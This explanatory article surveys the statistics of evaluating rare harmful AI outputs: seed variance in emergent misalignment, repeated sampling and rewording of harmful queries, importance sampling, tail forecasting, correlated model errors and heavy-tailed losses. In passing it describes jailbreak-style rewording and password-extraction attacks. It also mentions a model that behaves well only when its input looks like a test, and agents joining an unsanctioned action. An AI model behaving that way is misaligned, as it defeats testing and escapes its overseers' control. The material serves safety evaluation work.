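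Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained 12 open models to write insecure code, using two seeds for each, and tested them for emergent misalignment. Two models became misaligned with both seeds, three with only one seed, and seven with neither. The researchers scored alignment from 0 to 10 and compared each model with a version trained on secure code. For Llama 3.1 70B, the difference was 0.99 with one seed and 2.06 with the other, and only the larger difference was statistically significant. Both differences were in the same direction, so the study is better evidence that the size of the effect varies than that chance decides whether it occurs.

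*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the safeguards of 150 small models failed. The data recipe accounted for about 49% of the variance between models, the pretraining run for 32% and the random seed used in later training for 19%.

### What a developer can do about it

A developer releases the model from one training run and can test it before release. Suppose two training recipes produce models that make a certain serious mistake on 5% of the relevant queries, averaged over training runs. With the first recipe, nine runs in ten produce a model that never makes the mistake, and the tenth produces one that makes it on half of those queries. With the second recipe, every model makes it on 5% of them.

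If the developer tests 20 relevant queries, a faulty model from the first recipe has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing without a mistake. The developer can discard a faulty model and retrain, and will almost certainly end up with a sound one. Retraining doesn't help with the second recipe, because the next model will make the mistake just as often. So the recipe with more spread is better for a developer who tests for this mistake and can afford another run. If no test covers the mistake, a developer using the first recipe has a one-in-ten chance of releasing a model that fails on half of the relevant queries for every user, so a risk-averse developer would prefer the second.

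How much of the risk testing removes depends on how well the test predicts the behaviour that matters. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of that behaviour between training runs and $\rho$ its correlation with the test result. If both are normally distributed, the standard deviation that remains once the developer knows the result is

$$\tau\sqrt{1-\rho^2}.$$

A correlation of 0.9 still leaves 44% of the original spread, and a correlation of zero leaves all of it. For image classifiers, D'Amour and colleagues found correlations between the standard test and the corruption tests too weak to distinguish from zero, so a good standard score was almost no evidence that a particular copy would handle pixelated images. They recommend stress tests designed for the intended use. In one of their medical examples, models that read retinal scans varied more on images from a camera type absent from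 the training data, so a clinic with such a camera would need to test on its own images.

Training several models and keeping the best also works only if the test detects real differences between them. In the 2023 experiment with 1,000 copies of the smaller BERT, the top 15% on one set of examples scored just 0.09 points above average on another. When another full run is too expensive, the developer may be able to use an earlier saved version of the same model. Schreiber and Goldstein found that in five of seven cases of emergent misalignment, a version saved before the misalignment appeared had already learned at least 90% of the coding task.

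A test result applies only to the model that the developer tested. If the developer retrains with the same data and settings, the new model may behave differently and needs its own tests, including the stress tests that the old one passed. A researcher who claims that one training recipe is safer than another needs several runs of each, because the claim is about future models trained with those recipes.

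## Estimating and ranking rare harmful outputs

Retesting a retrained model helps only if the test can detect the behaviour in question. When harmful outputs are rare, an ordinary test will usually find none in either the original or the retrained model.

### What a clean test establishes

Suppose a model gives a harmful output on a share $p$ of queries, and an evaluator tries $n$ independent queries from the same population. The chance of seeing no harmful output is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

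$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a test of $n$ queries produces no harmful outputs, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate is about $3/n$. For 1,000 queries, the bound is about 0.3%.

Suppose one model has a harm rate of one in 10,000 queries and another has a rate of one in a million. If each is tested on 1,000 queries, there is about a 90% chance that neither produces a harmful output, and the evaluator would then report the same bound for both. Over 100 million queries, the first model would produce about 10,000 harmful outputs and the second about 100. Even an evaluator who already knew the first model's rate would need to run about 30,000 queries on the second model, with no harmful outputs, to establish that its rate is lower.

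The bound also assumes that the trials are independent. If a few unusual queries cause most of the harm, ten answers to each of 100 queries are not equivalent to 1,000 independent trials, because the evaluator has tried only 100 queries. But a single answer to each of 1,000 queries gives little information about what would happen if a user asked one of them repeatedly.

### Ten thousand answers to each query

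Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured what happens when someone repeats the same harmful query. They used 313 queries from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of requests that a model should refuse, and left out jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Five open models answered each query 10,000 times at temperature 1. Another language model graded the answers from 0 to 1, and those scoring 0.75 or above counted as harmful.

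The researchers also collected one *greedy* answer per query, in which the model always picks the most probable next word. The table shows the share of queries with at least one harmful answer. The middle column comes from a separate test of three of the models on 100 of the queries.

| Model | One greedy answer | 100 sampled answers | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | not tested | 99.5% |
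| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 11% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 17% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 5% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | not tested | 17.9% |

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B tie on greedy answers but may still have different average harm rates, because a greedy answer doesn't show how often a model's sampled answers are harmful. If a model refuses one query 60% of the time and another 99.99% of the time, its greedy answer may well be a refusal in both cases.

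Llama looks safer than Qwen if people ask each question a few times, but less safe if an attacker can ask thousands of times. With repeated sampling, Qwen answered more queries harmfully at first, and Llama overtook it after about 1,000 samples per query. As with pass@k, a query usually yields a harmful answer within $k$ attempts if its harm probability is well above $1/k$. Qwen therefore seems to have more queries with a harm probability of around 1% or higher, and Llama more with probabilities far below that.

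Errors by the automated judge could affect the last column. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would report at least one harmful answer for 63% of queries even if the model never gave one. The judge seems to be more accurate than this on Olmo, where it flagged at least one answer for 17.9% of queries. An error rate above about 2 in 100,000, spread evenly over the queries, would have produced a higher figure. But the judge may make more mistakes on another model's style of answer, so the ten-point gap between Llama and Qwen is less certain than the overall rise from 1.6%.

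### Importance sampling

Generating ten thousand answers per query takes too much computation for routine testing. Angell and colleagues reduced the number needed with *importance sampling*, a standard method for estimating the probability of rare events. The evaluator samples from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then corrects the estimate for the alteration.

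Let $h(x)$ be 1 if answer $x$ is harmful and 0 otherwise. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the original model gives this answer, and $q(x)$ the probability that the altered model gives it. Then

$$\operatorname{E}_{p}[h(x)] = \sum_x p(x)\,h(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,h(x) = \operatorname{E}_{q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,h(x)\right].$$

The evaluator samples from the altered model, gives each harmful answer the weight $p(x)/q(x)$, and averages the weights over all the answers, counting harmless ones as zero.

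For example, suppose the original model answers a query harmfully once in 10,000 times and the altered model does so half the time, with the same mix of harmful answers. Each harmful answer then has a weight of 1/5,000. Among 500 answers from the altered model, about 250 are harmful, and the estimate is (250 × 1/5,000)/500, or one in 10,000. Sampling the original model 500 times would produce no harmful answers in 95% of tests.

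In this ideal case, importance sampling needs about one ten-thousandth as many samples as direct sampling for the same precision. The reduction is much smaller in practice because the altered model's harmful answers differ from the original's, so the weights vary and a few large ones can dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues found that importance sampling matched the estimates from 10,000 direct samples using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For flattery and invented facts in answers to harmless queries, it was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size and helped most when the behaviour was rarest.

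The comparison is weakest for the rarest harms, where the method would be most useful. If a query produces 10 harmful answers in 10,000, the estimated rate is 0.1%, but the 95% interval is about 0.05% to 0.18%. At a true rate of one in 10,000, the reference sample would contain one harmful answer on average, and for still rarer harms there is no good reference to check against.

The altered model must also be able to produce every kind of harmful answer that the original can. If it almost never produces one kind, most samples will miss that kind and the estimate will usually be too low, even though the method's estimates are correct on average. Angell and colleagues' method also needs the model's weights, so outside evaluators can't use it on a closed commercial model.

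### The wording of the query

A precise estimate for one query may not apply to a slightly different one. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword 309 of the queries in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the safeguards. The probability of harm often changed by several orders of magnitude. In one example, Phi-4's estimated probability rose from about one in a million to 19%.

To check the estimates, the researchers took the rewording with the highest estimated risk for each of 100 queries and sampled 100 answers to it. The share of queries with a harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 5% to 31% for Phi-4. An attacker who tries different wordings can therefore get harmful answers to many more queries with 100 attempts than one who repeats the same words. The gap between Llama and Qwen also narrowed from 6 percentage points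 to 3.

These estimates can also be used to predict the risk from queries outside the test. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of queries whose harm probability is at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new queries exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1 - F(\tau)^n.$$

Angell and colleagues estimated $F$ from 30% of the reworded queries and predicted the other 70% well. This was a fairly easy test because they split the queries at random, so rewordings of the same question probably fell on both sides. The formula also can't predict anything more extreme than the test set contains. If no tested query has a harm probability above 50%, the estimated $F(0.5)$ is 1, and the predicted chance of finding one above 50% is zero for any $n$.

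### Forecasting the worst query

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study mostly by Anthropic researchers, tries to predict beyond the highest tested value. It defines a query's *elicitation probability* as the probability that one sampled answer to it shows a given behaviour, and the *worst-query risk* as the highest elicitation probability among $n$ queries.

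The method gives each query a score that increases with its elicitation probability $p$:

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p).$$

Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of queries that score above $\psi$. Jones and colleagues assume that in the upper tail, $\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b$, which is a straight line with a negative slope. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the score that one query in $n$ exceeds, they set $S = 1/n$ and solve:

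$$\psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}.$$

They chose a straight line because the largest values from many distributions come to follow a Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail has this form.

On this line, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies $-\ln p$ by the same factor. Suppose a test shows that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one query in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10,000. The factor is then two thirds, which gives the following forecasts.

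| Queries | −ln p | Elicitation probability that one query exceeds, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (tested) | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 2.7 | 6.5% |

For their main experiment, Jones and colleagues chose 19 pieces of dangerous information and had a language model write 100,000 queries aimed at each. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. To reduce computation, they used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which they could calculate without sampling. They forecast the worst query from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared the forecasts with the actual worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

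The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, though 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. So most forecasts were useful, but a developer relying on a single one could be badly wrong.

A fixed sentence is also a narrow measure, since a model can give the same information in other words. The researchers therefore ran a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling 100 to 500 answers per query and looking for a keyword anywhere in each answer. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but the probabilities were much larger than in the main experiment, which leaves less room for errors of many orders of magnitude. Forecasts of whether the worst query would exceed an elicitation probability of 50% were right 75% of the time.

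### The lognormal baseline

Jones and colleagues compared the straight line with a model in which $-\ln p$, the negative logarithm of the elicitation probability, is lognormally distributed, so the score $\psi$ is normally distributed. This model uses the mean and standard deviation of all the tested scores, not just the ten highest.

For worst-query risk, the lognormal model had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, compared with 1.7 for the straight line. It underestimated the risk in 72% of forecasts, compared with 34% for the straight line. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

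The next table averages the published errors over all the deployment sizes, in orders of magnitude.

| Queries tested | Straight line | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.02 | 2.41 |
| 200 | 1.70 | 2.40 |
| 500 | 1.63 | 2.35 |
| 1,000 | 1.34 | 2.33 |

More testing helped the straight line much more than it helped the lognormal model. With 1,000 queries instead of 100, the ten highest scores are further into the tail, so they are a better guide to even higher scores. In the lognormal model, the additional queries mainly make the description of typical scores more precise.

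The lognormal model did even worse at forecasting how many queries would exceed a high threshold, such as an elicitation probability of 50%. Its average error was about 3.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.8 for the straight-line fit, and the error grew as the test got larger. A small error in the height of the tail can cause a very large error in how often queries are predicted to exceed a fixed threshold.

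This is good evidence against judging rare behaviour from a curve fitted to typical queries. It is weaker evidence against the lognormal shape, because the two methods differ in both their assumed shape and their data. A normal curve fitted only to the highest scores might have done better. The experiment measured only the probability of harmful outputs, so it provides no evidence about whether the amount of harm they cause is lognormal.

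### Can the forecasts rank two systems?

In one experiment, Jones and colleagues tested whether the forecasts could be used to choose between two systems. A tester with a fixed budget wants to find the most dangerous query and can use either of two Claude models to write queries. The more expensive model writes better queries, but the budget covers fewer of them. The tester sees 100 to 1,000 queries from each model and must predict which would produce the more dangerous query if the whole budget were spent on it.

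The forecasts picked the right model in 63% of 223 comparisons, while always picking the model that won more often would have been right in 54%. When the two worst-query risks differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time, so they are somewhat useful for ranking, mainly when the difference is very large. This experiment ranked the models that write the queries, but ranking the models that answer them involves the same statistical problem of comparing two extrapolated tails.

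Part of the difficulty is that the line is fitted to only ten points. Even if the line has exactly the right form, this leaves a standard error of about a third in its slope. In the earlier example, changing the slope by that much moves the forecast for 100,000 queries from 1.7% to about 0.5% or 4.4%. Two systems would have to differ by considerably more than that for an evaluator to rank them confidently.

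### Why the straight line can fail

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, analysed the errors of this method. Their result for the highest score in deployment is approximately

$$\text{forecast} - \text{actual} = T + C - G.$$

$T$ is noise from the limited number of test queries. It tends to make the forecast too high when the line is fitted to ten points, which may be one reason Jones and colleagues saw more overestimates than underestimates. $C$ comes from curvature. The straight line is exactly right only if the scores have an exponential tail. The forecast is too low if the tail is heavier, as with lognormal or power-law scores, and too high if it is lighter, as with normal scores.

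$G$ is the error from a type of query that occurs in deployment but not in the test. If one query in a million belongs to a new type that defeats a model's safeguards, a test of 1,000 queries will almost certainly include none of that type. The scores of the other queries may contain no sign of it, so no method of extrapolating from them would account for this error.

In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, a model was supposed to keep a password secret. Optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 prompts has a 94% chance of containing at least one.

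The method also failed on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum used prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, the forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low even though the deployment set was only about eight times as large as the test set. Jones and colleagues had generated all queries on a given topic from the same instruction, so those queries were probably more alike than prompts from real users.

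Schwarzer and Niekum address this by training the model so that its tail is easier to forecast. In their two main experiments, this cut the forecasts' squared error by factors of about 14 and 60 and also lowered the worst-case risk. When they left out a safeguard in the training, the forecasts still improved, but the highest probability of revealing the password rose from about 0.11 to more than 0.5. A model can become more predictable by becoming more dangerous, so forecast accuracy alone is not a reason to prefer one model to another.

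### Matching the test to deployment

All these estimates depend on where the test queries come from. The 74% for Llama 3.1 8B is a share of harmful benchmark queries, and most people never send anything like them. To find out how much harm a deployed model would do, an evaluator also needs to know how often users send such queries and how many times they repeat them.

OpenAI tries to make its tests resemble deployment by replaying real conversations, a method described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). It takes the openings of past conversations, with identifying details removed, and has the new model write the next reply. Among types of bad behaviour whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation for GPT-5.4 correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. This is encouraging for behaviours common enough to appear in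 the sample, but a replay of $n$ conversations is still subject to the $3/n$ limit. Past conversations may also be a poor guide to how people will use a more capable model or how attackers will adapt to it.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use a different method that can reach rarer behaviours and needs no access to a model's weights. It breaks a small probability into a product of larger ones. Suppose the evaluator wants to know how often a prompt leads to an extremely long answer. The evaluator starts with 100 random prompts and keeps the 10 with the longest answers. Small changes to those prompts then produce 100 new ones, all with answers at least as long as the shortest of the 10. The evaluator repeats this until the required length is within reach. If there are three such steps and 20 of the last 100 prompts reach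 the required length, the estimate is

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.0002.$$

This takes about 400 prompts, while 400 ordinary random prompts would probably contain no such case.

Eshra and colleagues applied the method to ten open models and to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The estimates varied a lot with how they generated the prompts, which they constructed mathematically rather than collecting from users. They therefore recommend using the results to compare models under the same conditions and caution against treating them as rates in real use. A different set of prompts could change the order of two models, so an evaluator should check the ranking on several sets.

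The models tested are another limitation. Angell and colleagues tested small open models on single questions, without the long reasoning or tool use that is now common, and Jones and colleagues tested Claude models from 2024. The harm rates in both studies are therefore not estimates for current systems. Eshra and colleagues did test newer commercial models, but only for excessively long answers, which are easy to measure because a program can count the words. Most other harms require a judge, and a judge that misses a subtle kind of harm will miss it in every sample.

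### Estimating risk without finding a bad input

Importance sampling and step-by-step searches both work by producing examples of the bad behaviour. The Alignment Research Center is looking for a way to estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour from a model's internal structure, without finding an input that causes it. One reason is that a model might have learned to behave well whenever its input looks like a test. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Such a failure could be extremely rare among today's inputs and later become common.

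The Center illustrates the idea with an imaginary detector that flags an output as catastrophic only if it is too large in 20 respects at once. Suppose researchers find 20 features inside the network, one behind each excess, and each is active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability that all 20 are active together is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{100}\right)^{20} = 10^{-40}.$$

No feasible amount of sampling could confirm so small a probability, and the estimate depends almost entirely on the assumption that the features activate independently. If the same inputs activated all 20 features, the probability would be 1%. A useful method therefore has to determine how the features depend on one another, including any dependence that appears only in rare cases.

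When the Alignment Research Center made this proposal, its methods had not outperformed importance sampling. In 2025 it adopted the more specific goal of outperforming random sampling at understanding the outputs of neural networks, as its *Competing with sampling* describes.

Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports the first clear success. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a simple type of neural network. The researchers set the weights at random and estimated the average output without running the network on any input. Their algorithm starts with the distribution of the inputs and approximates how each layer changes it. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling while using less than a hundredth of the computation.

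The advantage was even greater for rare events. With about as much computation as running the network on $N$ samples, the algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than $1/N$ with an error of less than 30%. If $N$ were 10,000, such a probability would be about one in a million, whereas 10,000 samples without the event would show only that its probability is probably below 3 in 10,000. The algorithm saves calculations, but it often took longer to run than sampling because the researchers had not optimised it for the hardware.

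The result does not yet apply to any model that people use. The algorithm relies on the weights being random, but training gives them structure that the algorithm would have to track. The methods also break down as networks get deeper, according to AIcrowd, which is running a contest with the Alignment Research Center to improve them. The Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of its researchers, says that the Center has spent little time on real input distributions, such as the questions people send to a chatbot, and that it does not fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to turn structure in a network into a better estimate.

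## When many uses make the average sufficient

An organisation that runs an AI system thousands of times is affected by the total of its results, which can be predictable even when single results are not. If losses are additive and independent and have finite variance, the average loss is nearly enough to rank two systems, whatever their spread.

### Why spread averages out

Let the loss from one use have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. Variances of independent quantities add, so the total over $n$ uses has mean $nm$ and standard deviation $s\sqrt{n}$. The spread of the total relative to its mean is

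$$\frac{s\sqrt{n}}{nm} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\cdot\frac{s}{m}.$$

For a lognormal loss, $s/m = \sqrt{e^{\sigma^2}-1}$, which is 0.53 for the narrow system (σ = 0.5) and 2.91 for the wide one (σ = 1.5). If both have a mean cost of $1,000 per incident, the expected total for 10,000 incidents is $10 million. The standard deviation of that total is $53,000 (about 0.5%) for the narrow system and $291,000 (about 3%) for the wide one.

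To have a 99% chance of covering the total, the owner must set aside about 1% more than the expected cost with the narrow system and about 8% more with the wide one. A risk-averse owner would still prefer the narrow system, but a modest saving would outweigh that preference. If the wide system's mean cost were 10% lower, it would have less than a 1% chance of costing more than the narrow one over 10,000 incidents.

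### The chance of at least one harmful output

The average is also sufficient for one question about rare harms. Suppose a model answers $n$ queries once each, and query $i$ has elicitation probability $p_i$. For a given list of queries, Jones and colleagues define the *aggregate risk* as the probability of at least one harmful output, $1-\prod_i(1-p_i)$. If the queries are independent draws from one population with average elicitation probability $\bar p$, the expectation of the product is the product of the expectations, so

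$$\operatorname{E}\Big[1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)\Big] = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}\operatorname{E}[1-p_i] = 1-(1-\bar p)^n.$$

The result depends only on the mean. For example, an "even" model might answer every query harmfully one time in 10,000, while a "concentrated" model is harmless on 999 queries in 1,000 and harmful 10% of the time on the other one. Both have $\bar p = 1/10{,}000$, so over 10,000 queries both have a 63% chance of at least one harmful output. The whole distribution of the number of harmful outputs is also the same, because each new query independently has probability $\bar p$ of producing one.

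The chance of at least one harm is easy to confuse with the expected number of harms. If a system receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, the expected number of harmful outputs is 1 a day. The chance of at least one is 63%, because some days have several and others have none. Angell and colleagues give this example and approximate the daily chance as 1.

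The identity fails if people repeat queries. Suppose the 10,000 answers go to only ten different queries, each sent by 1,000 users. The even model still has a 63% chance of causing harm. The concentrated model has only about a 1% chance, because ten queries will rarely include a dangerous one. If they do include one, however, about 100 users get a harmful answer. A low average also gives little protection against an attacker who searches for the most dangerous query, because the attacker isn't drawing queries at random.

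### What correlation does to the total

If any two uses have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average loss $\bar L$ includes their covariances:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar L) = \frac{s^2}{n} + \frac{n-1}{n}\rho s^2 = s^2\Big(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\Big).$$

As $n$ grows, the last term shrinks toward zero and the variance approaches $\rho s^2$, so more uses cannot bring it below that value. The table shows the relative spread of the total for the two systems with equal means.

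| Uses | Narrow, independent | Wide, independent | Narrow, ρ = 0.1 | Wide, ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 291% | 53% | 291% |
| 100 | 5.3% | 29% | 18% | 96% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 2.9% | 17% | 92% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05% | 0.3% | 17% | 92% |

A correlation of 0.1 would be hard to notice in a small trial, but it makes the two systems very different over many uses. Suppose it comes from a lognormal factor that multiplies every cost in a given year, such as how quickly staff notice mistakes. In one year out of 20, the average cost per incident would exceed about $1,300 with the narrow system and $2,700 with the wide one, however many incidents there were.

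Statisticians express the loss of averaging as an *effective number* of independent uses,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho},$$

which never exceeds $1/\rho$. With a correlation of 0.1, a million uses average out no better than ten independent ones.

### Why copies of one model may fail together

When many users run the same model, its failures are independent if its failure rate is known and the users send independent queries, as in the identity above. Correlation comes from other things that the uses share, not from the shared model by itself.

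*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agents built on the same base model can all fail on the same input, which defeats the purpose of running several as backups. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) points out that even a varied group of models will also fail together if a corrupted search index gives them all the same false evidence. A faulty update to a widely used model would simultaneously affect every company that relies on it.

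Agents that communicate can also pass errors on. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how one agent accepts another's wrong output as input, and argues that agents built on the same model are worse at catching such errors because they share blind spots. In July 2026, about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined one unsanctioned action, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

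Uncertainty about the model has the same effect. In the earlier example of two training recipes, one run in ten produced a model that made a serious mistake on half of the relevant queries, and the other runs produced models that never made it. Before the run, mistakes on any two of those queries have a correlation of 0.47, which is the variance of the mistake rate between runs divided by the total variance (0.0225/0.0475). Averaging over a million uses of the resulting model therefore reduces the variance only about as much as averaging over two independent uses.

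### How correlated are errors in practice?

Most measurements come from tests in which several models, or one model several times, judge the same items. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven open models judge each item ten times, deciding whether an answer matched a reference answer. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, compared nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested ten open models on choosing the better of two responses, and *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check product labels. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) looked at forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini.

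| Study | Judgments per item | Correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Martinez | 10 by one model | 0.50 to 0.93 | 1.1 to 1.8 |
| Kohli | 9 models | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 configurations | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 models | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 3 models | 0.77 | 1.2 (calculated here from the correlation) |

Repeating a question to one model therefore adds little information, and asking several different models adds less than it would if their errors were independent. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation between judges was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so using different families made the errors less correlated but not independent.

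In Kohli's main test, all nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced less than one such item. The majority vote was right 72% of the time, about the same as the best single model and well below the 94% expected from independent judges. To account for shared difficulty, Kohli grouped items by how much people disagreed about them, but this explained only about 7% of the shortfall. The grouping would miss items that are hard for models but easy for people, and there may be some.

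More capable models may make fewer but more similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed more often in their errors, even after controlling for shared developers. This may be partly because the questions they still get wrong have one very tempting wrong answer.

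Backups can still be useful when errors are correlated. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had coding agents write 48 versions of a missile-defence program and ran each on a million inputs. At least two versions failed together on 429 inputs, but only 115 such inputs would be expected if failures were independent. Many versions, written by different agents and in different programming languages, made the same geometrical mistake of using the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them. Yet a majority vote of three versions failed on 131 inputs on average, while a single version failed on 387. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program. Without it, the single-version average would have been about 173.

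None of these figures measures the correlation between the losses of different users of a deployed system. The tests gave every model the same items, while users mostly send different queries, so their losses could be far less correlated. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for AI insurance, judges the risk that one cause will produce losses for many policyholders to be currently low or manageable, partly because insurers can exclude it from cover. It expects the risk to grow quickly as more companies depend on a few model providers. An insurance executive quoted in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) says insurers may be able to absorb a large loss from one customer, but can't easily price a failure at a provider that hits many customers at once.

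### Thresholds and irreversible harm

Even when uses are independent, the average loss can be a poor guide if losses do not simply add up. Suppose a regulator withdraws the owner's licence after any single incident that costs more than $100,000. Over 10,000 incidents, the wide system with a mean cost of $1,000 has about a 49% chance of at least one such incident and the narrow system has almost no chance, even though their total costs would be almost the same.

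An average can rank the systems here only if it is the average number of incidents above the threshold, which is the exceedance probability. By the identity above, the owner of the system with the lower exceedance probability is less likely to lose the licence. The same reasoning applies to irreversible harm. Jones and colleagues note that for high-stakes risks, even one failure can be catastrophic, so savings on the other uses may not compensate for it.

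If one failure is enough for a catastrophe, correlation between failures lowers the risk at a given average failure rate, because the failures bunch together and leave more periods with none. Correlation raises the risk if a catastrophe requires several failures at once, as with the imaginary detector that needed 20 features active together.

Losses can also compound. Suppose an AI trader reinvests all its capital in every trade, and each trade is equally likely to gain 60% or lose 50%. The average trade gains 5%, so expected capital after 100 trades is about 130 times the starting amount. But one gain and one loss together multiply the capital by 0.8, so the median outcome, 50 gains and 50 losses, leaves almost nothing. The high average comes from a few extremely lucky sequences of trades that most owners will never get.

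### The position of a single user

The operator of a fleet of AI systems bears the average loss, but a person who uses one system once bears whatever loss that use causes. A user who suffers one incident is far more likely to lose over $10,000 with the wider-spread system, even though the systems have equal means. The operator could remove this difference by compensating users, since the fleet's total loss is predictable and a small charge per use would cover it. Compensation works for lost money, but less well for a missed diagnosis or a leaked secret.

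The fleet average also doesn't show whether the same people keep experiencing the failures. As with repeated runs of one task, a 1% failure rate could mean that most regular users eventually experience a failure, or that the system never works for 1% of them and always works for the rest. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) therefore focuses on the probability that all the models a person encounters fail together, rather than on each model's own error rate.

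Kim and colleagues simulated this in hiring. Each of 20 firms interviewed the quarter of applicants that it ranked highest. If the firms had chosen at random, 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview. When each firm ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, though some of them may have been unsuitable for the job.

In another simulation, each firm could hire only one person. When all the firms used the same model, applicants who found a job got one they liked better, on average, because the favoured applicants had several offers to choose from. But applying to more firms helped the other applicants less. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to find a job if the firms ranked people at random, but only about twice as likely if they all used the same model.

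## Heavy tails and other distributions that break the rankings

The average loss over many independent uses approaches its expected value quickly if the loss from a single use has a finite variance. Some distributions that insurers fit to catastrophe losses have an infinite variance, and a few have an infinite mean. If a system's losses follow such a distribution, a test of ordinary size can make it look safer than a system that is far less likely to cause an enormous loss.

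### The tail index

A loss has a *power-law tail* with *tail index* α if, for large $x$, its exceedance probability is close to

$$P(X > x) = C\,x^{-\alpha}.$$

With α = 1, losses above ten times a given size are a tenth as common as losses above that size, and with α = 2 they are a hundredth as common. A smaller α means a heavier tail. In the *Pareto distribution*, this formula is exact for every loss above a minimum θ, so $P(X > x) = (\theta/x)^{\alpha}$.

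The tail index determines which *moments* are finite. The $k$th moment is the mean of $X^k$, and for a positive quantity it equals

$$\operatorname{E}[X^k] = \int_0^\infty k\,x^{k-1}\,P(X>x)\,dx.$$

In the tail, the integrand is proportional to $x^{k-1-\alpha}$, so the integral is finite only if $k$ is less than α. The mean is infinite if α is 1 or less, and the variance, which depends on the second moment, is infinite if α is 2 or less. Expected shortfall is infinite whenever the mean is. If the mean is finite, a Pareto's expected shortfall is its quantile times α/(α − 1). That is three times the quantile for α = 1.5 and eleven times for α = 1.1.

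A simple random quantity can have an infinite mean. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, give the example of 1 divided by a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The time an agent needs for a fixed job would have this kind of distribution if its speed were equally likely to be anything from zero to some maximum.

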